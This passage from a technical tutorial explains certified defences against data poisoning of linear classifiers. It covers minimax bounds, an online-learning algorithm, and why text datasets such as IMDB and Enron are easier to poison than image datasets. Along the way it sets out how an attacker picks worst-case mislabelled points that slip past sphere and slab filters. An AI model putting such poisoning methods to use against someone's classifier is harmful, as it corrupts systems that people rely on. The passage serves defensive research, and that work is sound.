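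2. They add the loss on the poisoned points, which gives C(θ̂) + P(θ̂). The hinge loss is never negative, so this sum cannot be smaller than C(θ̂).
3. They treat the defender as keeping every clean point, including those outside F. This replaces θ̂ with θ̃, the model that the defender would get from all the clean points plus the poison that passed the filter.

Written as a chain, the steps are:

```
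worst test loss
   ≈  max over D_p of   C(θ̂)                           (step 1)
   ≤  max over D_p of   C(θ̂) + P(θ̂)                    (step 2)
   ≈  max over D_p of   C(θ̃) + P(θ̃)                    (step 3)
   =  max over D_p inside F of  min over θ of  C(θ) + P(θ)
   =  M
```

The last expression is the minimax loss M, the highest training loss that an attacker limited to F can force on a defender who then fits the best model. Because the hinge loss is never below the 0/1 error, M is also an approximate upper bound on the share of test points the model misclassifies. If M is 0.07, no attack should push the test error much above 7%.

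The inner minimum appears because θ̃ is defined as the model that minimises C(θ) + P(θ). The attacker loses nothing by keeping all the poison inside F, because the defence discards any point outside F, so that point adds nothing to the training loss, while a point inside F adds zero or more.

Only the inequality in step 2 is certain to hold. Step 3 can make the bound too low. Since θ̃ minimises C(θ) + P(θ), the sum for θ̃ is never larger than the sum for θ̂, so M could understate the real defender's loss. The difference should be small if the filter does not remove clean points that matter to the model.

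Step 2 can make the bound too high because it counts the loss on the poisoned points as damage, although the filter's owner doesn't care whether the model classifies those points "correctly". This extra loss is close to zero if the trained model fits the poison well, but if the model fits it poorly, the extra loss can be large while the clean loss stays low. Koh and colleagues point out that this can happen when the poison fraction is small, since training may then minimise the total loss by fitting the clean points and leaving the poison with a high loss.

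The main difficulty of the bilevel problem is that the attacker and the defender work on different losses. The three steps remove this difficulty, because in the definition of M the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, as in a zero-sum game.

M also covers an attacker who adds fewer than εn points. An extra point adds a loss of zero or more for every θ, so it cannot lower the minimum. Extra poison might lower the real test loss, however, by cancelling some of the damage. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that, under mild conditions, the attacker can do as much harm with the full budget as with any smaller one. One sufficient condition is that all the clean data lies inside the set of allowed points. A filter that discards some clean data breaks this condition, but they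 give another condition that covers linear classifiers with hinge loss.

### Letting the attacker choose second

M is still hard to compute as written, because the attacker chooses a whole dataset before the defender trains on it. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order, so that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker responds to it. Choosing second lets the attacker do at least as well as before, so the result is an upper bound on M.

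Suppose that there were only two models and two poisoned datasets, with these training losses:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the attacker chooses first, the defender answers A with model 1 and B with model 2, so the attacker picks B and the loss is 0.3. If the defender chooses first, the attacker answers model 1 with B and model 2 with A, so the defender picks model 2 and the loss is 0.6. Having the defender choose first therefore gives a valid upper bound, but here the bound is twice the true value.

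The gap closes if both players can mix their options. If the attacker builds a dataset with five ninths of its points from A and four ninths from B, both models have a loss of about 0.47, so the defender cannot get below that. If the defender could average the two rows, with weight one third on model 1 and two thirds on model 2, the loss would be about 0.47 against either dataset, and the attacker could not raise it.

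Both kinds of mixing are possible in the poisoning problem. The attacker can divide the poisoned points between several locations. The defender can average the weights of two models, and because the hinge loss is convex, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average of the two losses. The only obstacle is that the attacker has a whole number of points and may not be able to divide them in exactly the right proportions, but this hardly matters when there are many points.

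### One worst point instead of a whole dataset

The reversed game also makes the attacker's choice much simpler. Once the defender has committed to weights θ, the best position for one poisoned point doesn't depend on the others. The total poison loss is then a sum of εn separate terms, and the attacker maximises it by adding εn copies of the point in F with the highest loss.

The training loss under that attack is

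```
U(θ) = C(θ) + ε × (the highest ℓ(θ; x, y) of any point (x, y) in F)
```

In the original problem, an attacker on the Enron spam filter at a poison fraction of 0.03 has to choose 124 e-mails together, each with 5,166 word counts, or about 640,000 numbers in total. Computing U(θ) requires finding only one such e-mail.

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ, including badly chosen ones. The proof takes two lines. Let θ₀ be any model and D_p any poisoned set inside F:

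```
lowest training loss with D_p   ≤   training loss of θ₀ with D_p
                                ≤   U(θ₀)
```

The first inequality holds because the defender's best model does at least as well as θ₀. The second holds because none of the εn points in D_p can have a higher loss under θ₀ than the worst point in F. Since D_p was arbitrary, U(θ₀) covers every attack, including the one that achieves M.

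The defender never has to use θ₀ outside this calculation. A poor choice of θ₀ still gives a valid bound, but one that is higher than necessary. The θ that minimises U(θ) gives the tightest bound of this kind.

That search is manageable because U is convex in θ. For each fixed point (x, y), the hinge loss is convex, and the maximum of any collection of convex functions is also convex. This holds whatever shape F has, even if F is a set of separate points, such as all e-mails with whole-number word counts. If the defender penalises large weights, Koh and colleagues add the penalty to U, which keeps it convex.

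### A classifier with one weight

A small example illustrates these quantities. Half the clean points are at x = +1 with label +1, and the other half are at x = −1 with label −1. The classifier has a single weight θ and no intercept, so the score of a point is θx. The filter keeps any point within distance r of its class centroid.

Every clean point has yx = 1, so the average clean loss is

```
C(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ)
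```

With r = 3, the filter keeps points labelled +1 if x is between −2 and 4, and points labelled −1 if x is between −4 and 2. For a positive θ, the worst point labelled +1 is the one furthest to the left, at x = −2. Its score is −2θ, and its loss is 1 + 2θ. The point x = 2 with label −1 is equally bad. So for θ of zero or more,

```
U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε(1 + 2θ)
```

At a poison fraction of 0.1, raising θ from 0 to 1 removes the clean loss of 1 and adds only 0.2 to the poison term. Beyond θ = 1 there is no clean loss left to remove, and U increases. Negative weights are worse for both terms. The minimum is therefore at θ = 1:

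```
U(1) = 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3
```

No attack within the rules can force the training loss above 0.3. An attacker can force it to 0.3 by putting all the poison at x = −2 with label +1, since the defender's best response is again θ = 1. M is therefore exactly 0.3, so reversing the order of the game does not loosen the bound in this case.

However, the model θ = 1 classifies every clean point correctly with zero loss. The whole 0.3 comes from the poisoned points, which the model gets badly wrong. Other attacks can't raise the clean loss either. While θ is below 1, raising it by a small amount lowers C by that amount and raises the poison's contribution by at most 0.2 times that amount, so training always ends with θ at 1 or higher, where the clean loss is zero. The true worst case is therefore 0, while the bound is 0.3. If new data also falls on the same two points, this difference comes entirely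 from step 2. Steps 1 and 3 lose nothing because every clean point sits exactly on its centroid and passes the filter.

Suya and colleagues later derived a similar bound, inspired by this method. They evaluate it at the model trained on clean data, without searching for a better θ. They also replace the loss of the worst point with a simpler and larger quantity, computed from the range of scores that the allowed points can have. In the example, the clean model θ = 1 gives the allowed points scores from −4 to 4, a range of 8. Their bound is then 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 0.9, which is valid but three times as high as 0.3. They note that the clean model may not be the best choice, because the allowed points may have a large range of scores under it.

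### Finding the worst point in a sphere and a slab

With many features, finding the worst point takes a small optimisation of its own. The hinge loss is highest where y⟨θ, x⟩ is lowest. For the combined sphere and slab filter, Steinhardt and colleagues therefore solve this problem once for each label y:

```
minimise over x:   y⟨θ, x⟩
subject to:        ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y²
                   |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y
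```

They then take whichever of the two solutions has the higher loss. Each problem is a quadratic program because the sphere constraint involves squares of the entries of x. The allowed region is convex and the objective is linear, so standard software can find the exact minimum.

If the sphere is the only constraint, there is a simple formula for the answer. The attacker starts at the centroid and moves the full distance r_y in the direction that lowers y⟨θ, x⟩ fastest. The lowest value is

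```
y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ − r_y‖θ‖
```

The attacker gains more from the radius when the weights are large.

The slab sometimes reduces this gain. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the radius is 3, and the slab limits the first coordinate of a positive point to between 0 and 4. If θ is (0.5, 0), the worst positive point inside the sphere is (−1, 0), with a loss of 1.5. The slab excludes that point, which lowers the worst loss to 1. If θ is (0.5, 0.5), which weights both features equally, adding the slab lowers the worst loss only from about 2.121 to 2.118, because the attacker can still move the point along the second feature, which the slab doesn't restrict.

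The same method works for other filters and losses if there is an efficient way to find the worst point. Logistic regression leads to the same minimisation because its loss also rises as y⟨θ, x⟩ falls. For text, the whole-number constraint makes the problem much harder, so Steinhardt and colleagues leave it out when they compute the upper bound.

### The algorithm

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with a procedure that also produces a candidate attack. The procedure takes the clean data, the feasible set, the poison fraction, a step size η and a limit ρ on the length of θ.

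```
Start with θ₀ = 0, z₀ = 0, λ₀ = 1/η and U* = ∞.

For t = 1, 2, ..., εn:

  1. Find the worst feasible point:
       (x_t, y_t) = the point in F with the highest loss under θ_(t−1)

  2. Record the bound:
       U* = the smaller of U* and
            C(θ_(t−1)) + ε ℓ(θ_(t−1); x_t, y_t)

  3. Update the model:
       g_t = ∇C(θ_(t−1)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ_(t−1); x_t, y_t)
       z_t = z_(t−1) − g_t
       λ_t = the larger of λ_(t−1) and ‖z_t‖/ρ
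       θ_t = z_t / λ_t

Output U* and the candidate attack (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_εn, y_εn).
```

Step 2 of the loop records exactly U(θ_(t−1)), because the point found just before is the worst one for that model. U* is the lowest value recorded so far. Every recorded value is a valid bound, so U* is too, even if the loop stops early.

∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which a function increases fastest. The vector z is the sum of all the steps against the gradient, and dividing it by λ gives the model θ. At first λ is 1/η, so each round moves θ by η times the gradient. If θ would become longer than ρ, λ increases just enough to keep its length at ρ.

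In a small example, the procedure runs on the one-weight classifier with 60 clean points and a poison fraction of 0.1, which gives six rounds and six poisoned points. The radius is 3, the step size is 0.5 and the limit ρ is 2.

| Round | θ | Clean loss | ε × worst loss | U(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
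| 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first round θ is zero, every point has a loss of 1, and the procedure can pick any of them. Suppose it picks x = −2 with label +1. The gradient of the clean loss is −1, and the poisoned point contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the total is −0.8. Subtracting half of this from θ moves it to 0.4. Rounds 2 and 3 each raise θ by another 0.4. By round 4, θ has passed 1 and the clean loss is zero, so only the poison term is left and θ falls by 0.1 per round.

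The result is U* = 0.3, and the candidate attack is six copies of the point at x = −2 with label +1. A defender who trains on the 60 clean points and these six gets θ = 1 and a training loss of 0.3. The upper bound equals the loss the attack achieves, so the duality gap is zero. With a less convenient step size, θ might have ended near 1 instead of exactly at 1, and U* would have been slightly above 0.3.

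Real data can require many more rounds. For handwritten 1s and 7s, with 13,007 clean images and a poison fraction of 0.3, the loop runs about 3,900 times and solves two quadratic programs each time. A user who only wants the bound can run it for longer, since additional models can lower U* but never raise it. But the candidate attack needs exactly εn points. In their later version, Koh and colleagues first run some rounds without recording the points, so that the attack leaves out those chosen against the earliest models.

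### Regret

Steinhardt and colleagues use a concept from online learning to show how close U* must come to the candidate attack's loss. In online learning, a player makes a decision in every round and then finds out the resulting loss. The losses can come from any source, including an opponent who chooses them to do as much harm as possible.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round the player guesses a number between 0 and 1, an adversary reveals a number in the same range, and the player's loss is the squared difference. No strategy can guarantee a low total loss, because the adversary can choose numbers that are hard to guess. A fairer comparison is with the best single guess for all rounds, chosen with every number known in advance. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of that fixed guess.

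A player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, whatever the adversary does. For 1,000 rounds, the bound is less than 32, or about 0.03 per round. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. Its total regret may still increase, as it can in this game, but only more slowly than T.

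In the poisoning problem, the decision in round t is the model θ_(t−1). The opponent responds with the worst feasible point, and the player pays

```
f_t(θ_(t−1)),   where   f_t(θ) = C(θ) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t)
```

The regret after T rounds is then

```
Regret(T) = f_1(θ_0) + f_2(θ_1) + ... + f_T(θ_(T−1))
            − min over θ of [ f_1(θ) + f_2(θ) + ... + f_T(θ) ]
```

The technique of playing a no-regret learner against an opponent who always gives the best response predates this application. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), which uses it for a different problem, credits it to Freund and Schapire (1999).

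### How far the bound can be from the attack

Proposition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues connects regret with the duality gap. Let A be the training loss that the defender reaches after the candidate attack, that is, the lowest value of C(θ) + P(θ) with the poison found by the algorithm. If the loss is convex, then

```
A ≤ M ≤ U*     and     U* − A ≤ Regret(εn) / (εn)
```

The first part follows from the definitions. The candidate attack is one of the attacks that M covers, so its loss cannot exceed M. U* is the lowest of several valid upper bounds.

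The proof of the second part is short. Let T be εn, the number of rounds.

1. The point in each round is the worst one for the current model, so f_t(θ_(t−1)) equals U(θ_(t−1)). The first line of the regret is therefore the sum of all the recorded values of U.
2. Dividing the sum in the second line by T gives C(θ) plus ε/T times the total loss on the points found. Since T = εn, the factor ε/T is 1/n. This expression is exactly the training loss on the clean data plus the candidate attack, and its minimum over θ is A.
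3. The average regret is therefore the average of the recorded values of U, minus A.
4. U* is the lowest recorded value, so it is no higher than the average. It follows that U* − A is at most the average regret.

In the six-round example, the recorded values add up to 3.3, so their average is 0.55. The candidate attack achieves a loss of 0.3, so the average regret is 0.25. The proposition therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.25, and the actual gap is 0. The guarantee is loose because the average includes the high values from the first few rounds, while U* is the lowest value recorded.

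The proposition is useful only if the learner's average regret is small. Steinhardt and colleagues state a limit for their own update rule:

```
Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + sum over t of ‖g_t‖²/(2λ_t)
```

With a step size on the order of 1/√T, the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed gap. If the limit ρ keeps forcing λ upwards, the average regret falls faster, on the order of (log T)/T. The algorithm as written runs one round per poisoned point, so the guarantee is strongest for large datasets and high poison fractions.

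For a fixed defence with a convex loss, the computed bound and the candidate attack's loss must therefore nearly agree if there are enough rounds and the solver finds the worst point each time. Both measure training loss, including the loss on the poison. A small duality gap thus shows that U* is close to M, but not that M is close to the worst test loss. In the one-weight example, the gap was zero even though no attack could harm any clean prediction.

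### Radius and class separation

The picture changes if the attacker has more poison. With the radius still at 3 and a poison fraction of 0.6,

```
U(θ) = (1 − θ) + 0.6(1 + 2θ) = 1.6 + 0.2θ     for θ between 0 and 1
```

Raising θ now adds more loss on the poison than it removes from the clean data, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the bound is 1.6. The clean model, θ = 1, would give a valid but looser bound of 1.8.

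This time the danger is real. Suppose the attacker puts all the poison at x = −2 with label +1. The defender then minimises

```
max(0, 1 − θ) + 0.6 × max(0, 1 + 2θ)
```

Between θ = −1/2 and θ = 1, this equals 1.6 + 0.2θ, so it falls as θ decreases to −1/2. There the poisoned points have a score of 1 and a loss of zero. Decreasing θ further would only raise the clean loss, so training stops at θ = −1/2. The points at x = +1 have a score of −1/2 and the points at x = −1 have a score of +1/2, so the model misclassifies every clean point. The clean loss is 1.5. Since the poison contributes nothing to the total, step 2 adds no slack for this attack.

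The attacker can do slightly more damage with less extreme points. Poison at x = −1.7 gives θ ≈ −0.59 and a clean loss of about 1.59. As the poison approaches x = −5/3, the clean loss approaches 1.6, so the bound is as tight as possible.

A smaller radius changes the result completely. With r = 0.5, the filter keeps points labelled +1 only if x is between 0.5 and 1.5, and points labelled −1 only if x is between −1.5 and −0.5. Every allowed point is on the correct side of zero. The worst of them has yx = 0.5, so

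```
U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε × max(0, 1 − 0.5θ)
```

At θ = 2 both terms are zero, so the bound is 0 for every poison fraction, but the limit ρ has to allow θ to reach 2. If θ can only reach 1, the poison at x = 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and the bound is 0.5ε, or 0.15 at a poison fraction of 0.3. The model still classifies all the allowed points correctly, but with too small a margin.

The same calculation works for other values:

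| Radius | Poison fraction | Bound on M | Highest clean loss an attack can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 0, if θ can reach 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | close to 1.6 |

The centroids are 2 apart. If the radius is less than 1, no poisoned point can cross zero, and one model fits everything that passes the filter. If the radius is larger, the worst point is r − 1 beyond zero. Lowering θ reduces the poison's contribution at a rate of up to ε(r − 1) and raises the clean loss at a rate of 1, so the attacker can reverse the classifier only if ε(r − 1) is more than 1. This requires a poison fraction ε above 0.5 at a radius of 3, and more poisoned points than clean ones at a radius of 2.

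The actual damage jumps at this threshold, but the bound rises gradually before it. At a poison fraction of 0.4 and a radius of 3, the bound is already 1.2 while the clean loss is still zero. A high bound may mean that the attacker is close to succeeding, that the model fits some of the poison badly, or both.

In the example, a small radius removes no clean data because all the clean points of a class are in one place. Real classes are spread out, so a filter needs a larger radius to keep most of the clean data. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the filter's radius.

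Suya and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional problem that includes this spread. Each class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the attacker may place points anywhere between −u and u with either label. To keep the problem solvable, they restrict the classifier's weight to +1 or −1 but let it have an intercept. They prove that an optimal attack needs only two locations, x = −u with label +1 and x = u with label −1, which are the most extreme mislabelled points available.

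If the attacker has enough poison to reverse the weight's sign, the error becomes one minus the clean error. With class means at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.5, it rises from about 2.3% to 97.7%. Reversing the sign is easier with a larger u and harder when the means are farther apart relative to σ. An attacker who can't reverse it can still cause some errors by shifting the intercept, though well-separated classes limit that damage too.

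## Which datasets can be defended, and why?

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their algorithm on four datasets with the same kind of filter and got very different results. An attacker who adds 30% poisoned data can do little damage on two image datasets, but 3% nearly doubles the error on a dataset of film reviews.

### Four datasets, one defence

In each experiment the learner is an SVM behind an oracle defence that combines the sphere and the slab.

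| Dataset | Task | Training points | Features | Test error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1s against 7s | 13,007 | 784 pixels | 1% |
| Dogfish | photographs of dogs against fish | 1,800 | 2,048 network features | 1% |
| Enron | spam against legitimate e-mail | 4,137 | 5,166 words | 3% |
| IMDB | favourable against unfavourable film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 words | 12% |

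The Dogfish features come from Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, so the SVM works with the network's description of each photograph instead of the pixels.

The upper bound on the training loss stays below about 0.1 on both MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, even at a poison fraction of 0.3, which means 3,902 added images for MNIST-1-7 and 540 for Dogfish. The same calculation certifies an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. Without poison, the test hinge loss is 0.03 and 0.05, so under these bounds an attacker could at most roughly double a small loss. None of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the test error above 4%.

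The bounds are tight here because the candidate attack has a training loss almost equal to the bound and, except at small poison fractions, the trained model fits the poison almost perfectly. Nearly all of the loss therefore falls on clean points, so counting the loss on the poison as damage hardly inflates the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues think the model fits the poison so well because it can fit any point that passes the filter without getting worse on the rest of the data. Training does so once there is enough poison to make it worthwhile.

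On MNIST-1-7, all the points in the candidate attack have the negative label. Most are clustered around a single location at the edge of the feasible set, although the algorithm could have placed them anywhere the filter allows.

The candidate attack did more damage than label flipping or the gradient method. The filter probably explains much of label flipping's weakness, since the flipped copies must also pass it. When the classes are far apart, a typical 7 labelled "1" lies too far from the centroid of the 1s to pass, so the attacker can only use unusual images.

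### Why text is easier to attack

On IMDB, adding 750 poisoned reviews (a poison fraction of 0.03) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centroids. Enron was also much easier to attack than the image datasets. Label flipping failed on text, as it had on images, and the gradient method could not run because word counts must be whole numbers.

On both text datasets, the upper bound on the loss was far above the loss the candidate attack caused. For a fixed defence, the two should be nearly equal only if the solver finds the worst allowed point in every round, which it did not do for text.

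The bound is too high because Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the requirement that word counts be whole numbers. Suppose 100 words each have a weight of −0.1, and the filter allows a squared distance of up to 1 from a centroid at zero. A fictitious text that contains a tenth of each word has a squared length of 100 × 0.01 = 1, and it lowers the score by 1. A real text can contain only one of those words within that limit, which lowers the score by 0.1, so dropping the requirement makes the attacker ten times as strong in this example.

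The attack is also weaker than it could be because it has to consist of possible texts. For Enron, the researchers used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to search for the worst e-mail with whole-number counts, but the search can stop before finding it. IMDB was too large even for an approximate search, so they solved a relaxed problem that allowed fractional counts, then rounded the counts at random, which can make the attack much weaker. The worst case on IMDB is therefore at least 23%, and Koh and colleagues later found stronger attacks on both text datasets.

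Steinhardt and colleagues plot the filter's limits to explain why images and text differ. In MNIST-1-7, the classes are far apart compared with the region the filter allows. In IMDB, the class centroids are close together, and the limits barely restrict the attacker. They attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the allowed region without moving the classes further apart.

This fits the earlier calculations with spheres, in which the strength of the defence depended on the distance between the classes relative to the radius. But the evidence for it is a comparison of plots from two datasets, which also differ in many other ways.

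### Datasets that resist poison without a filter

Suya and colleagues looked for a more precise explanation by removing the filter. Their attacker can submit any valid input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. For Dogfish and Enron, an input is valid if each feature lies between its lowest and highest values in the data. They ran four leading attacks, including one based on Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm, against linear SVMs and logistic regression models at a poison fraction of 0.03. For each dataset, they reported the attack that did the most damage.

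The poison added 2.4 percentage points to the SVM's error on MNIST 1–7, 2.7 on MNIST 6–9 (another pair of digits) and 31.9 on Enron. Logistic regression gave similar results. Different attacks usually did about the same damage to a given dataset, so the dataset mattered much more than the attack.

Suya and colleagues describe the added error on Dogfish as about 9 points, but their table gives 7.9. Both figures count errors on the training data as well as the test data. On the test data alone, the error rose from 0.8% to 31.8%, which would put Dogfish with Enron. The error on the clean training data rose only from 0.1% to 6.5%. The attacker in these experiments knew the test images, and with so few examples and so many features, the attack could exploit accidents of that particular test set. The researchers therefore argue that the high test error overstates the damage on new photographs.

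Dogfish thus needs a filter, but a good one can protect it. With the oracle filter in place, ten times as much poison never raised its test error above 4%. The 10% certificate also covers attacks that nobody had invented in 2017, but only if the training loss is close to the test loss. The later results give some reason to doubt that the two are close for Dogfish.

### The best possible attack

Four failed attacks do not prove that MNIST 1–7 is robust, so Suya and colleagues define the attack they would ideally like to measure. In the notation used so far, with F now containing every valid input, the optimal attack solves this problem:

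```
choose D_p to maximise   the error of θ̂ on the true distribution p*
subject to               every point of D_p lies in F
                         D_p has at most εn points
where                    θ̂ = the model with the lowest training loss
                             on D_c ∪ D_p
```

This attacker maximises the share of clean points the model misclassifies, whereas the minimax loss M also includes the loss on the poisoned points.

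Nobody can solve the problem above exactly for a real dataset of this size. Suya and colleagues define a second version in which probability distributions replace the clean and poisoned datasets, and they prove that the two versions approach each other as the amount of clean data grows. With high probability, the errors under the two optimal attacks differ by at most

```
2ρ √(κ / b)
```

Here ρ limits how fast the error can change as the weights change, b measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and κ is the largest difference between the average loss on the sample and the expected loss. The theorem requires b to be above zero, which a penalty on large weights ensures. For linear classifiers, κ shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so this limit shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/4), and it takes about 16 times as much data to halve it.

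The definition also shows that some known attacks are not optimal. Under mild conditions, an optimal attack never does less damage when it has more poison, but several of the attacks tested on Enron did less damage with more. A suboptimal attack can still be enough to test whether poison substantially degrades a classifier. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests this on eight datasets, with poison budgets of 5–20%, and notes that an effective attack suffices.

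### The exact answer for two bell curves

Suya and colleagues worked out the exact optimal attack for the one-dimensional problem in the previous section, where the attacker places points between −u and u and the classifier's weight is either +1 or −1. Their solution assumes that the two classes are equally common.

The earlier example had class means at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.5. With the correct weight of +1, the average clean hinge loss is about 0.20. With the weight reversed, it is about 2.00. The attacker puts half the poison at −u with the label +1 and half at u with the label −1. Each poisoned point then has a loss of 1 + u under the correct classifier and zero under the reversed one. Training prefers the reversed classifier when

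```
0.20 + ε(1 + u) > 2.00,   or   ε(1 + u) > 1.80
```

At a poison fraction of 0.03, the attacker must be able to place points more than 59 units from zero. At 0.3, about 5 units is enough. Moving the class means to −2 and +2 raises the distance needed at 0.03 from 59 to about 99 units.

If the attacker can only shift the intercept, the error under the best attack is

```
½ Φ((−D + 2s) / 2σ) + ½ Φ((−D − 2s) / 2σ)
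```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, D is the distance between the class means, and s is the furthest that the poison can move the boundary. With means at −1 and +1 and a poison fraction of 0.03, s is about 0.04, and the error rises only from 2.28% to 2.31%. The clean points near the boundary resist the shift.

Fixing the weight at +1 or −1 makes the outcome all or nothing. When the weight could vary, in a simulation with 10,000 training points and means at −10 and 0, the error rose gradually with u. With extreme poison, a large weight increases the training loss, so training shrinks the weight. This brings the scores of the clean classes closer together, so a small shift of the intercept misclassifies more points. At the same u, the attack did more damage to datasets with a larger spread.

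### Measuring separation, spread and constraint size

Real datasets have many features, so the three quantities from the one-dimensional problem need a direction. Suya and colleagues measure them along a weight vector θ, leaving out the intercept:

```
Size_θ(F) = highest ⟨θ, x⟩ of any point in F
            − lowest ⟨θ, x⟩ of any point in F

Sep_θ     = | average ⟨θ, x⟩ in the positive class
            − average ⟨θ, x⟩ in the negative class |

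SD_θ      = √( p₊ × variance of ⟨θ, x⟩ in the positive class
             + p₋ × variance of ⟨θ, x⟩ in the negative class )
```

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two classes. Size is the projected constraint size, which is the range of scores available to the attacker. Sep is the distance between the classes, and SD is the spread within them.

To measure Sep, SD and Size on a real dataset, the researchers train a model on clean data and use its weights, θ_c, as the direction. They then score the clean test points that the model classifies correctly. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply all three quantities by ten without changing any prediction, so they compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size.

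Suppose a model has two features between 0 and 1, with weights 2 and 1, so scores run from 0 to 3 and Size is 3. If the average scores of the two classes are 2.4 and 0.6, Sep is 1.8. With an SD of 0.3, Sep/SD is 6 and Sep/Size is 0.6. Adding 100 rare words, each with a weight of 0.05 and present in 1% of the examples of both classes, leaves Sep at 1.8 and hardly changes SD, because an honest text contains about one of them. But an attacker can put all 100 into one text, so Size rises from 3 to 8 and Sep/Size falls to about 0.23. Irrelevant words on IMDB could help an attacker in the same way.

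If F has no limits, good separation does not protect a dataset. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that a single poisoned point can make undefended linear or logistic regression learn any weights the attacker chooses, whatever the honest data. The point must cancel the combined gradient of the honest examples at those weights, and an attacker with unrestricted features can always construct such a point.

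Suya and colleagues also connect these quantities to an upper bound for general distributions, the looser relative of U(θ) from the previous section. For the hinge loss, it is

```
error under the optimal attack  ≤  L(θ_c) + ε × (1 + Size_θc(F))
```

where L(θ_c) is the expected clean loss of the model trained on clean data. Constraint size appears in the formula, but separation and spread do not. They affect the bound only through L(θ_c), which tends to be low when the classes are compact and far apart.

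The proof also requires the clean model's decision boundary to lie within the range of scores that F allows. The researchers leave this condition out of the theorem because they expect it to hold in practice. If every allowed point scored between 3 and 4, Size would be 1 and the formula would give each poisoned point a loss of 2, but a point with a score of 4 and the label −1 would actually have a loss of 5.

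The bound can be very high. If the class averages were 2 apart in score, a Sep/Size of 0.01 would mean a Size of 200. At a poison fraction of 0.03, the second term alone would then be about 6, which is useless as a limit on an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Suya and colleagues also searched for a better model than θ_c, as Steinhardt and colleagues do. The resulting bound was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7, where the best attack reached 3.6%, and 34.9% for Dogfish, where the best attack reached 8.7%. These bounds do not show that MNIST 1–7 is robust without a filter, so the case for its robustness still rests on failed attacks and the two ratios.

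### How well the ratios match the damage

These are the results for the SVM at a poison fraction of 0.03:

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
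| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Adult is a set of census records, and Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of e-mails closest to the clean model's boundary. The ratios are high for the three datasets that Suya and colleagues class as robust and very low for the two versions of Enron. Clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability by comparison, since poisoning does the most damage on Filtered Enron, which has the lowest clean error, and little on Adult, which has by far the highest.

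The researchers did not attack IMDB themselves because the attacks ran too slowly, but they did measure its ratios. Its Sep/SD is 2.57 and its Sep/Size is 0.002, less than a hundredth of the value for MNIST 1–7. This supports the 2017 explanation that IMDB leaves the attacker a lot of room compared with the distance between the classes.

A correlation across seven datasets could have some other cause, so Suya and colleagues also changed MNIST 1–7 itself. First they let the attacker use pixel values up to some maximum above 1, which is impossible for real images but enlarges F without changing the clean data. As the maximum rose from 1 to 10, Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the added error rose steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points. With the maximum at 5, Sep/Size was 0.05, the same as for Dogfish, and the added error was 7.8 points, close to Dogfish's. The experiment is good evidence that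 constraint size itself matters, though such a close match with Dogfish may be luck.

To test the effect of separation, they replaced digits far from the boundary with copies of digits close to it. This lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55, and the added error rose to 8.1 points. But Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so either change could explain the higher error.

### What a filter can change

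On this account, a filter helps by reducing the range of scores available to the attacker. It cannot bring clean points of one class closer together or move the two classes apart. A filter should therefore help more when the classes are compact and far apart than when they overlap.

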